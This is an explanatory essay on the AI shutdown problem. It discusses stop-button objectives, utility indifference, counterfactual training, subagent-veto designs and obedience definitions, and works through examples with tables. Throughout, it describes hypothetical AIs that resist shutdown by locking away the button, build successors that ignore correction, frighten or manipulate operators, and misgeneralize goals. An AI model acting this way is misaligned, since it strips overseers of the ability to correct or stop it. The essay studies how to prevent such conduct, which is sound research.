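# Distribution shift when an objective requires coverage of counterfactual situations

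## What it means for an objective to cover situations that do not occur

Designers train a machine-learning system by choosing an objective, which is a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and adjusting the system to raise the score. Most objectives score what the system does in cases that arise or cases that resemble them. Some objectives that researchers have proposed for AI safety also score what the system would do in cases that will probably never arise. A system trained on such an objective learns largely from situations unlike those it will encounter in use, and machine-learning systems often fail when their inputs change in this way. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and how to address it in training.

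The standard example is an AI with a stop button. Its operators want it to stop if people wish it to, and otherwise to keep working. On most days nobody wishes it to stop. A record of those days, however long, can't be used to distinguish an AI that would shut down on request from one that would lock the door to the button, because both would simply keep working. An objective that separates the two has to score what the AI would do if somebody reached for the button, even if nobody ever does.

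Philosophers who write about the problem define good behaviour conditionally for the same reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) attributes two requirements to Thornley: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it does not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper then restates the problem for any kind of request in specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a request because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Under either version, an agent can satisfy or violate the conditions even if no one ever presses the button or makes a request.

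### Situations, policies and weights

A *situation* is one complete setting in which the system may have to act, including how the people in it behave. If an operator reaches for the button at nine o'clock in one case and waits until ten in another, those are different situations, even if everything else is the same. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The system uses the same policy in every situation, so it can act differently in two situations only if it can observe some difference between them or if it acts at random.

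A *coverage objective* scores a policy across a stated set of situations, whether or not they occur. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

J(π) = w(s₁)·V(π, s₁) + w(s₂)·V(π, s₂) + … + w(sₙ)·V(π, sₙ)

Here π is the policy, V(π, s) is its expected score in situation s, and w(s) is the *weight* of that situation, or its share of the objective. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

*Stop button*, an online essay, proposes an objective of this kind that is the sum of two terms. One measures whether the button gets pressed and the AI stops, supposing that a human tries to press it. The other measures the AI's ordinary performance, supposing that no human tries. The essay likens the result to a fixed 50 percent uncertainty about whether the AI ought to stop, so half the weight falls on an event that may never happen. A sequel, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*,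 concedes that "a human tries to stop it" does not pick out one situation, because people could try at different times and in different ways. The designer has to choose a distribution over these possibilities and average over it. No fact about the world determines which distribution to use, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

*Coverage* is the extent to which training or testing includes the situations on which the objective scores the system. If an objective gives weight to a situation that training never reaches, coverage is incomplete, however good the objective is.

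The idea of coverage applies to more than stop buttons. Probably Approximately Correct learning is a branch of learning theory that studies performance on a fixed task from sampled examples. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from this framework and replaces the single task with a distribution over many "proxies". Each proxy has its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for an acceptable loss, and a further rule combines performance across all of them. The paper's central question is how many proxies a learner must observe to do well on the rest, which is a question about coverage.

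### Three rules, two policies

A weighted sum with fixed weights is an *expected-value objective*, which averages the score over situations drawn from a fixed distribution. A designer who distrusts the weights could instead judge a policy by its worst score or by its *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the score the policy gets. These three rules can rank two policies differently.

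The AI with the button could follow either of two hypothetical policies. Under "Busy", it works at full speed and misses many attempts to stop it. Under "Watchful", it keeps checking whether anyone wants it to stop, which slows it down a little. On the third kind of day, a flood has cut the AI off from everybody, and no policy can achieve much.

| | Nobody wants to stop it | Someone reaches for the button | Flood | Weighted average | Worst score | Largest regret |
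|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | | |
| Busy | 100 | 40 | 10 | 93.7 | 10 | 60 |
| Watchful | 90 | 95 | 5 | 89.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Best achievable | 100 | 100 | 10 | | | |

The average favours Busy because ordinary days make up most of it. The worst score also favours Busy, but only because Busy scores five points higher in the flood. Regret favours Watchful, because Busy falls 60 points short of the best available score on the day when someone reaches for the button, while Watchful never falls more than 10 points short.

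Two policies can be ranked in only two orders, so two of the three rules must agree. Which two agree depends on the weights, which affect only the average. With equal weights, Watchful averages 63.3 and Busy 50, so the average gives the same ranking as regret. If the flood keeps its weight of 0.01, the average's ranking reverses when the weight of the day with the button reaches about 0.15.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the regret rule its exact form. The objective of *minimax expected regret* is to choose the policy π that makes the largest expected regret, over all allowed distributions Λ of situations, as small as possible:

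min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

where G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret when situations come from Λ. If the rule allows every distribution, the harshest one for a given policy puts all its weight on the situation where that policy's regret is greatest, which is why the table needs only the largest entry. The maximum over Λ does all the work. Under one fixed distribution, and with a policy that can tell which situation it is in, ranking by least expected regret and ranking by highest average come to the same thing, because the best achievable average is then a constant. In the table that constant is 99.1, so Busy has an expected regret of 5.4 and Watchful 9.5, and Busy wins again.

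All three rules are older than machine learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces equal weighting to Laplace, the worst-case rule to Wald and minimax regret to Savage. It also gives a more extreme example of how the worst-case rule can fail. One policy scores 0 in both of two situations, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1.

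In their appendix, Dennis and colleagues define one policy as totally dominating another if its worst outcome is better than the other's best. They prove that, in a finite setting, any ranking of deterministic policies that respects total domination and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal can be written as a weighted average, with weights that may differ from policy to policy. The three rules therefore differ in whether the designer fixes the weights in advance or lets them shift towards the situations where a given policy looks bad.

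### Setting a variable and observing it

A *counterfactual situation* is one that differs from what actually happens, usually because a designer has set one variable by hand. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation do(X = x) for an *intervention* that forces the variable X to take the value x. This differs from observing that X = x, as the stop button example shows.

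Suppose that a serious fault occurs on one day in a hundred. Operators press the button on 90 percent of those days, and somebody presses it by accident on 1 percent of the others. In 10,000 days there will be about 90 presses because of a fault and 99 by accident, so an observer who knows only that the button was pressed should think a fault about 48 percent likely. If an experimenter instead presses the button on days picked at random, the chance of a fault on those days is still 1 percent, because the choice of days doesn't depend on whether there is a fault.

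An intervention on a variable removes one factor from the joint probability, the probability of that variable given its causes. The ordinary probability of a fault together with a press is P(fault) × P(press | fault). Under do(press), the second factor disappears because the button's usual causes no longer determine whether it is pressed. P(fault) stays the same, so the press is no longer evidence about whether there was a fault. The press still has its usual effects, so the signal travels down the wire and the AI, if it works properly, shuts down.

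An objective built from interventions removes the link between a variable and the evidence that predicts it. A comment on *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a small game in which an AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, a button goes down if the coin showed heads and stays up if it showed tails. A paperclip scores 2 if the button goes down, a staple scores 1 if it stays up, and anything else scores nothing. An AI that follows the coin averages 1.5 a round, and an AI that always makes paperclips averages 1. If the objective instead sets the button by intervention, down half the time and up half the time, the coin no longer predicts the button. Following the coin then averages 0.75 and always making paperclips still averages 1, so the policy that does worse in the real game scores higher under the objective.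 The AI therefore has no reason to react to a sign that people are about to press the button.

If the designer sets the button's position, that position carries no information about what people want. *Stop button* sets the wish instead. The AI runs its own causal model of the world and keeps resetting the variable "a human wants to press the button" to the chosen value, whatever the model would have produced. In the model, the button still responds to the wish, but the AI's actions can no longer affect the wish. In the comments on *Stop button*, its author adds that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. This is true of the variable's effects, but as a critic in the same thread objects, it does not restore the inference from the variable back to its causes.

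### Two gaps

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system sees in training and those it meets in use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a cleaning robot that learns strategies in an office and then uses them on a factory floor, where some are dangerous. Researchers who write about coverage pay particular attention to *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and that may learn to head for the corner rather than for the cheese. Many shifts amount to interventions, such as moving an object in an image or adding noise to an input, but Richens and Everitt note that others, such as a bias in how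 cases are selected, do not fit that description naturally.

An objective can score different situations from the ones that occur. This gap differs from distribution shift because it is part of the objective, so training cannot remove it. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gives a clear example. A hidden three-sided die decides what happens to the button. With a small probability ε a mechanism blocks it, with the same probability a mechanism presses it, and otherwise it works normally. The objective counts only the cases in which a mechanism interferes. If ε is one in a thousand, the objective gives no weight to 99.8 percent of what happens. Even if an AI trained on exactly the scored cases, in exactly the right proportions, and reached a perfect score, the objective would still place no value on what happens when the button works.

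The AI in this example cannot see the die, so it cannot behave well when a mechanism interferes and badly otherwise. However, the objective still distorts its implicit beliefs. The objective counts only cases in which human intentions have no influence on the button, so the AI acts as if a press were unrelated to whether anyone meant to press it. It would even accept bets that make sense only on that assumption.

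Besides rare events, this second kind of gap can also arise when an objective sets people's wishes by hand, so that the wish to stop the AI does not depend on what the AI does. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* points out that real people react to the AI's behavior. The situations that occur may therefore differ from all the scored ones in how the wish came about, even if the wish itself is the same.

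A designer who trains faithfully on the situations a coverage objective scores will train mostly on situations that do not occur, and so creates a distribution shift on purpose. Training on real use avoids that shift, but it includes few or none of the rare cases the objective was written for.

Researchers hold four main views on how to train under these conditions. Advocates of *counterfactual corrigibility* would reward the AI for making outcomes depend on what people want, and would measure that dependence across many imagined wishes. Under *counterfactual oversight*, overseers judge a random subset of real cases, which they pick only after the system has acted, so any case could have been picked. Researchers who train for minimax expected regret look for the situations where the policy falls furthest short of what was achievable and train it on those. Others expect training to miss some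 situations whatever the designer does, and would have the system ask for help or hold back when it meets one.

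## Rewarding an AI for how it would respond to different human wishes

Designers usually reward an AI for what actually happens. If people may switch the AI off, doing so affects its score, which gives the AI a reason to influence whether they do. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictures someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

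Rewarding the AI for shutting down can create the opposite fault. An AI that scores higher by shutting down than by working has a reason to press the shutdown button itself, or to alarm people until they press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building AIs whose goal is to shut down, partly because one that worked out how to escape human control would switch itself off rather than harm anybody. Goldstein calls such manipulation a major challenge for this design but argues that it is less serious than it looks.

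Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. They wanted an AI that would shut down safely when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any systems it builds. They analysed several utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a number, and found none that met all their requirements.

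A made-up case shows how little room ordinary rewards leave. People want to stop an AI one day in five, and normally succeed 95 percent of the time when they try. The AI scores 0 for its work if it stops, and it can choose among five plans.

| Plan | Score for work if nobody tries to stop it | Chance that it stops if somebody tries | Average score for work | Average with 1 point added for stopping |
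|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Lock the door to the button | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Press the button at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Frighten people into pressing it | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Watch people and press it for them | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

If the AI earns points only for work, it locks the door, but if it also earns a point for stopping, it presses the button at once. Changing the size of the reward for stopping doesn't help, because leaving the button alone beats locking the door only if that reward is more than about 0.95, and beats pressing the button only if it is less than 0.90.

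### Compensating the AI for a press

Utility indifference is an attempt to cancel the incentive exactly. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch, so that the AI has an incentive to keep the switch working but none to prevent or cause a press. A fixed reward can't achieve this, because the AI's loss from a press changes with its prospects. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace a line of work from Armstrong onwards in which the designer adjusts the reward to match the loss.

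In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, by Wentworth and Lorell (2024), a reader quotes a version of this idea that Soares once wrote down using interventions. U_N is the AI's ordinary utility function, U_S is the one that favours shutdown, and E[…] is an average:

- if the button stays up, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)]
- if the button goes down, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)]

Whether or not the button is pressed, the AI gets the score it actually earns plus the score it would have expected if the opposite had happened. As long as nothing else links the press to the scores, the average total is E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)] however likely the press is, so the AI gains nothing by changing that likelihood.

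Carey and Everitt report that an indifferent AI need not maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, make sure that it receives the correct instruction, or avoid building subagents that resist correction. They credit Taylor (2016) with an improved version, *causal indifference*, which scores the AI under an intervention on the instruction. Such an AI prepares for every instruction and avoids building subagents that would ignore an instruction, but it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

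Researchers disagree about whether anyone has fixed the original version. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell cited a 2019 paper in which Holtman claims to have done so. Wentworth replied that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown, because until the button is pressed it acts as though it will pursue its ordinary goal indefinitely. The reader answered that the agent in Holtman's own simulation could build such a successor but doesn't, and offered to program any counterexample that Wentworth could specify. Wentworth then proposed a test case in which the AI can only choose between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. He expected the agent to prefer the first machine.

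### Setting the wish instead of the button

*Stop button*, whose author writes as tailcalled, moves the intervention one step back, from the button to the wish to press it. The utility function is

U = B_s + V_f

B measures whether the button goes down and the AI shuts down, within a minute or so. V is whatever the designers originally wanted the AI to achieve, and it may be unsafe. The subscript s marks an intervention on the wish that makes somebody try to press the button, and f marks one that makes everybody refrain. The AI's reward includes both terms, whatever people really want.

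In the table above, the first column of figures is V_f and the second is B_s. Their sum is 1.85 for leaving the button alone, 0.91 for locking the door, 1.00 for pressing the button at once and 1.80 for frightening people. Locking the door raises V_f by 0.01 but lowers B_s by 0.95. If the AI presses the button at once, it does none of the work. Frightening people reduces the work done and gains nothing, because the AI's behavior doesn't affect whether anyone tries to press the button. In one term somebody always tries, and in the other nobody does.

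The best argument for the proposal is that it doesn't require carefully balanced rewards. If stopping counts k times as much as work, leaving the button alone beats both locking the door and pressing the button for any k between about 0.01 and 18. With ordinary rewards, no value of k did that. Setting the wish also gives the AI an incentive to keep the button working, because a locked door lowers B_s. It wouldn't if the designer set the button itself, since the press would then happen in the AI's calculation even if nobody could reach the button.

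The last plan in the table scores 1.87, which is better than leaving the button alone. tailcalled predicts this result, saying that the AI would build an elaborate system to detect whether people want to stop it, and would press the button for them once it was sure. tailcalled doesn't consider this a terrible problem, but thinks a less obsessive AI would be neater. The AI would also have a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't try to press the button, and in the worst case it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death.

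The essay gives other cases where the objective helps or fails. If people come to trust the AI so much that they decide to destroy the button, B_s falls, so the AI has a reason to persuade them to keep the button. If hostile aliens try to press the button, the AI can protect it and still press it whenever humans wish. But if the aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press it, the AI doesn't stop them. The most serious failure occurs when the AI delegates. If it stops on request while its drones go on to kill everyone, it still scores well on both terms, because B covers only the AI itself. To fix this, tailcalled would look to an impact measure, which penalizes large effects on the world.

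The objective also gives the AI no reason to please people. The AI never reasons that bad behaviour would make people want to stop it, because it calculates as if its actions had no effect on what they want. If the designers want it to behave well while it runs, they have to write that into V.

### Making the training data

An AI can't learn B_s from real days on which nobody wants to stop it, so the designer has to create that wish artificially. tailcalled assumes the AI has learned a two-part model of how the world changes. One part predicts physical events and the other predicts what people do. They interact only through people's bodies. The physical model supplies what a person sees, and the human model supplies the forces the person's body applies. To change what people want, the designer replaces the human model and keeps the physical model the same. In a gridworld, a simple simulated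 world made of squares, the designer could do this by giving the simulated human a reward or penalty for pressing the button.

Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a scenario and let the AI's current policy act in it, inside the model, while nobody wants to stop it.
2. At some point, swap in people who do want to stop it.
3. Adjust the policy so that the button goes down and the AI stops.
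4. In other runs, never make the swap, and adjust the policy to do its ordinary work better.

The delay in the second step matters because if the wish were there from the start, the AI could tell immediately which kind of run it was in. Long runs are expensive, so the designer would have to rely partly on estimates of future scores.

Using the AI's current policy matters too. Suppose the policy has begun to build a fortress with the button inside. After further training, the AI might stop building fortresses, build one but leave it open whenever people want to stop it, or learn to spot the artificial wishes of training and lock the fortress at all other times. For the third outcome, it would have to distinguish a wish the designer imposed from one its own conduct had provoked. tailcalled argues that the training data discourage this distinction, because the simulated people have already watched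 the fortress go up when the designer imposes the wish. The data therefore include cases in which people have ordinary reasons to object and the correct response is still to let them press the button.

The same procedure is supposed to prevent manipulation. Training adjusts a policy in whatever direction raises its score. Acting more or less frighteningly doesn't change whether the wish arrives, so the policy can't raise its score that way.

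The proposal requires that the simulated attempts mostly consist of things real people would do, and that they cover the range of human behaviour reasonably well. Otherwise, tailcalled warns, a person might have to act in some very specific and unnatural way before the AI would let them stop it. For example, if every simulated person walks calmly to the button, the AI may learn nothing about how to respond to someone who shouts from the next room.

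This condition is hard to meet. A person who can do one of two things at each of 30 moments has more than a billion possible courses of action. In the discussion, tailcalled conceded that such a large range of behaviour seems to need a separate solution, which the causal method was never meant to provide. The stop button is an easy case because the right response is always to shut down as soon as possible. Covering more kinds of behaviour also leaves less weight for each, including the one that actually occurs.

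### What the AI has to believe

Nate Soares, first author on *Corrigibility*, objected in the comments that a good design should make sense without an explanation of how the AI is trained. He wanted to know what the finished AI would believe and try to achieve.

Soares began by imagining an AI on two different days. On Monday, its prospects for ordinary work get worse, and shutting down starts to look more rewarding. It could behave menacingly until people try to shut it down, but it doesn't, because a wish that it caused itself does not count. On Tuesday, it is preparing to kill everyone. People want to stop it, but it locks the doors, because its own behavior caused this wish too. Soares could not see how an AI could ignore the wishes it might provoke on Monday and still respect the ones it provoked on Tuesday.

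tailcalled answered that the AI treats people's behaviour as evidence about which term of the objective applies, and also as something that it cannot influence. Soares tried to express this as a belief about coins.

In the version with one coin, the AI believes that a toss has already settled what people want. Its score is B if the coin landed heads, meaning they want to stop it, and V if it landed tails, meaning they never will. The AI can't change the result, but it can try to find out what it was. Soares described an AI that wakes up, frightens people and watches whether they go for the button. If they do, it shuts down. Otherwise, it gets on with its work and ignores the button from then on. He claimed that this AI would outscore one that spends resources preparing for both cases. tailcalled agreed that the AI would have a strong incentive to find out which case it was in, but denied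 that it could do so by frightening people. In training, people may not want to stop the AI until later, so those who stay calm in the morning may still want to stop it in the afternoon.

Soares therefore added a second coin, which lands at an unknown time and decides which score counts. Until then, the first coin controls what people want but has no effect on the score. An AI scored this way would be safe only after many years. Suppose the chance that the second coin has not landed halves every year. After three days, the chance that it has landed is below 1 percent, so an AI that sees people reach for the button will attribute this to the first coin and resist, since the second may still come up tails. After 20 years, the chance that the second coin has not landed is about one in a million, so the AI takes what people want as good evidence of how it landed.

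tailcalled replied by redefining the two cases. The subscript s would cover every sequence of events in which somebody tries to stop the AI at some point, and f only those in which nobody ever does. Soares translated this into a version with several coins. If the first comes up tails, nobody ever wants to stop the AI and its score is V. If it comes up heads, the score is B, and further coins at unknown times turn the wish on and off. Soares thought that this AI would pick up a human and scare them. If a coin only permits the wish, and something ordinary still has to trigger it, a fright is the quickest way to find out whether the wish is possible.

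tailcalled objected that frightened people might hide what they want until they could act on it safely. The AI would learn more by making the button easy to reach, because people who want to press it and can press it will do so. But tailcalled also admitted that some manipulation might speed things up, such as pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible. The incentive to provoke people is therefore weaker than Soares suggested, but it does not disappear.

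To remove it, the chance process has to settle everything about the wish, including when people feel it and how strongly. Soares ended with a version of this kind. A random path D(t) gives the strength of people's wish to stop the AI at each time t. The AI is certain that its actions have no effect on D, and it believes that

U = B if D(t) ever rises above a fixed threshold, and U = V otherwise.

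Under this belief, scaring people cannot create the wish or bring it out sooner. The AI has a reason to watch people closely but no reason to manipulate them about the button. Soares said he couldn't break this version in 30 seconds, and he counted that as progress.

This version depends heavily on how likely the different paths are. tailcalled pointed out that if the path consists of endless independent coin tosses, it will almost certainly cross the threshold eventually, so the AI should press the button immediately. Even with only a 1 percent chance of crossing each day, the chance of no crossing in 1,000 days is about 0.004 percent. To avoid this, the designer would have to give substantial probability to paths that never cross.

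The AI must also falsely believe, or act as if it believed, that its behaviour doesn't affect whether people want to stop it. Soares noted that anyone could win money from such an AI by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts frighteningly. tailcalled gave a more worrying example, in which someone offers the AI $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. The AI accepts because it assumes that the unsafe act won't make shutdown more likely.

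tailcalled defended the false belief on the grounds that the designer selects it for a purpose. The process that trains the AI uses the correct objective, so people can predict the AI's behaviour from B_s + V_f and the real world, without having to trace the consequences of the false belief. This defence assumes that training really does produce the intended policy, which Soares doubted.

Soares later compared the proposal with one that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already considered. In both, a hidden variable outside physics determines whether the AI ought to shut down. In MIRI's version, the AI does not regard the button press as evidence about that variable, but it acts on the press anyway. In tailcalled's version, the AI regards the press as evidence but believes it cannot influence the press. Soares thought that this gives tailcalled's AI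 a reason to keep the button, but makes its beliefs less accurate and more fragile.

### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell use interventions too, but they assign one to each of two parts of the AI. Their toy problem has two steps. The AI acts, someone presses the button or leaves it alone, and the AI acts again. Inside it are two subagents:

- Subagent 1 maximizes E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations], where u₁ represents ordinary work.
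- Subagent 2 maximizes E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations], where u₂ favours shutdown.

Each subagent can veto any action, and after a veto the AI takes a default action. The subagents can also negotiate and make binding contracts. Neither will accept an action it expects to be worse than the default, whereas *Stop button* adds two scores together, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on the other.

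Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about this AI. First, the subagents bet all their influence on whether someone presses the button. Subagent 1 promises to obey subagent 2 if someone does, subagent 2 promises to obey subagent 1 if no one does, and each thinks it has given up nothing. After a press, the AI therefore acts only on u₂. Second, the AI keeps its options open in the first step. For example, subagent 2 would normally veto an attempt by subagent 1 to build a successor that pursued only u₁. Third, the AI does not manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks anything in the world can affect it. They are least confident of the third claim, since bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs might give a subagent a reason to manipulate the button.

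A commenter challenged the third claim with an example in which someone has entered the AI in a lottery. Winning would bring many paperclips and make the AI harder to shut down. The commenter argued that both subagents would agree to keep the button up after a win. He then simplified the case to three equally likely scenarios. Both subagents score 0 in scenario A, where someone presses the button, and in scenario B, where nobody does. In scenario C, the AI controls the button, and subagent 1 scores 6 while subagent 2 scores −6.

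| Plan for scenario C | Subagent 1, observing that the button is up | Subagent 2, observing that the button is down | Subagent 1, under do(unpressed) | Subagent 2, under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The first two columns of figures show the commenter's calculation. If the AI leaves the button up in scenario C, subagent 1 includes the big win in its average, and subagent 2 no longer includes the big loss. Both averages improve, so both subagents agree to the plan. Wentworth replied that this treats the state of the button as something the subagents observe, whereas the design sets it by intervention. The last two columns show the results with the intervention. All three scenarios remain equally likely whatever the AI plans, so neither subagent gains. The commenter agreed that he had used ordinary conditional probabilities.

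The lottery objection therefore fails against the design as stated, but it would apply to an AI that replaced the intervention with an observation. Another commenter recalled that MIRI had run into a related failure. An AI that assigns zero probability to a press would rig the button to go down whenever its luck was bad, because it counts only the cases where the button stays up.

Other objections are harder to answer. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, but neither cares whether a human can reach it. The commenter who raised the lottery suggested that the subagents would happily put the button in a high-security vault. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the AI would not particularly care if one of its plans killed the operators as a side effect. An AI that maximizes B_s + V_f would care about both access to the button and the operators' survival, because a wish to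 stop it has no effect unless people can act on it. To get this advantage, *Stop button* gives its AI a less accurate belief about people, while Wentworth and Lorell's AI is wrong only about the button.

Another commenter proposed a successor that follows u₂ forever if someone presses the button in the first round and u₁ forever if nobody does. Each subagent is sure it will win, so neither vetoes the plan. Usually nobody will press the button that early, and the successor will then ignore any later press. A reader correctly replied that the toy problem contains only one chance to press the button, but this means the guarantee covers only that chance.

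Wentworth and Lorell would handle later presses with one subagent for each time at which the button might first be pressed, plus one for the case in which it never is. To make the AI follow more general instructions, they would need a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions. Ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible sequences. If each subagent independently vetoed 1 percent of proposals, only about one proposal in 30,000 would be accepted by all of them. A commenter who raised a version of this difficulty thought that the design might still solve the shutdown problem. Another replied that, in the case of timing, subagents for neighbouring moments have almost the same goals, so their vetoes would not be independent.

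The veto can also block useful work. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 points at every later step. Subagent 2 is sure the AI will shut down at the next step, so it may consider only the loss. Wentworth replied that this depends on how the points enter u₂, since the two subagents have separate utility functions. Similarly, if the default action is to do nothing, and subagent 2 can't do better than that, it will veto everything else.

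### Obeying requests that nobody makes

Carey and Everitt supply exact definitions for this line of work. In their model the AI makes a first decision, a human then decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI makes a second decision, after which it either shuts down or does not. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the AI and any subagents have shut down. They define *obedience* as

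P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Because of the intervention, this condition applies even if nobody ever makes the request. They also define a weaker condition, obedience *on distribution*:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

The weaker condition only rules out cases in which the AI is actually asked to stop and carries on. The running example is a chatbot that maximizes the time people spend talking to it. If no user ever asks it to stop, the chatbot satisfies the weaker condition automatically, even if it would have responded to such a request by opening a new chat window to keep the conversation going.

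Obedience isn't enough to make the AI safe, because people may not request shutdown when they should. Carey and Everitt add two requirements. The human must be *vigilant*, which means requesting shutdown whenever, given the available information, it has a better expected result than letting the AI continue. The AI must be *cautious*, which means that shutting it down does no harm on average. Caution rules out an AI that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to switch it off. They prove that if an AI is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, its expected benefit to people is at least zero.

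The proof uses obedience only for requests that people actually make. If a designer could be certain which requests would come, the weaker condition would be enough for this result. The case for rewarding responses to imagined wishes is therefore that designers do not know what people will ask for or how they will ask.

The proposals in this section fall short on vigilance. An AI that maximizes B_s + V_f has no reason to tell people that something is wrong, because it calculates as if their wishes did not depend on what they know. tailcalled maintains that B_s gives the AI no reason to hide its faults, but accepts that V probably would give it one. tailcalled considered adding another counterfactual in which everybody trusts the AI, so that it would have nothing to gain by winning their trust, but trust is much harder to define than an attempt to press a button.

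## How the real situation can end up with almost no weight

tailcalled hoped to go beyond the stop button to richer kinds of control, in which people can ask for many different things. After Soares's criticism, tailcalled accepted that the counterfactual situations would then multiply exponentially and that most of them would be nothing like reality. What really happens may then carry so little weight in the utility function that training never makes the AI behave well there.

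In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled writes the designer's choice of weights into the objective by replacing B_s + V_f with

U = E[B_s], averaged over s drawn from P, + E[V_f], averaged over f drawn from Q

where P is a distribution over ways of wanting to stop the AI and Q is a distribution over ways of not wanting to. For meals, the sum would have one term for pizza, one for chilli, one for stir-fry and so on. In the comments on *Stop button*, tailcalled sketched a still broader version in which the designer draws a complete set of human preferences for each run and scores the AI by them. tailcalled had a hard time seeing this work in practice, because it is doubtful that anyone can infer people's values from their behaviour.

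### A small training error can hide a complete failure

Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy can tell the situations apart. The best policy then does as well as possible in every situation, so a trained policy falls short of the best average by exactly its weighted average regret:

w(s₁)·r(s₁) + w(s₂)·r(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)·r(sₙ)

Here r(s) is the policy's regret in situation s. If training gets within ε of the best average, this sum is at most ε. Regret is never negative, so no single term can be larger than the sum. For the real situation c, this gives w(c)·r(c) ≤ ε, and therefore

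r(c) ≤ ε / w(c)

Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing once w(c) is at or below ε.

Suppose people make ten yes-or-no choices and the designer gives the same weight to each of the 1,024 possible courses of events. The real course then has a weight of about 0.001. If ε is 0.01, the bound allows a regret of about 10, which rules nothing out. A policy that scores 0 in the real course and perfectly in all the others loses only about 0.001 of the average score. A policy could even fail completely in ten courses and still be within ε of the optimum.

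| Yes-or-no choices | Possible courses | Weight of the real course | Largest regret possible if ε = 0.01 | ε needed to keep regret at or below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.64 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

The bound describes only what could happen, since training might spread its errors thinly over all the courses and leave the real one fine. There is some evidence that training doesn't always spread errors this way. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the mix,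 and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, stayed near zero at 30 percent and reached 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. At a 20 percent share, the smaller model had memorized almost none of the biographies even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best by storing whatever reduces its total error most, so it should store nothing about a rare fact until the fact's frequency passes a threshold. In their experiments, doubling a model's size slightly more than halved the threshold. If responses to human wishes worked the same way, each doubling would make room for roughly one more yes-or-no choice.

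But biographies are unrelated facts, whereas the right responses to different wishes usually have a lot in common. If a single rule, such as doing whatever people last asked for, works in all 1,024 courses, then all the weight favors learning that rule. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for calculating the slope between two points, a task with a general rule. However, that threshold applied to the share of slope problems as a whole, and the models that passed it could solve randomly generated problems. A tiny weight on the real situation is therefore most worrying when that situation requires something the common rule doesn't provide.

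### When situations look alike

If the policy can't tell the situations apart, it can fail in the real one even when training is perfect. To illustrate this, take the same 1,024 courses and suppose that they all look identical when the AI has to act. It can take one of two actions:

- The first scores 1 in the real course and 0 in every other course.
- The second scores 0 in the real course and 0.01 in every other course.

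The first action averages about 0.001 and the second about 0.01, so the best policy under this objective takes the second action and fails completely in reality. The first action would have the higher average only if the real course had a weight of more than about 0.0099. With equal weights, that happens only if there are at most 100 courses.

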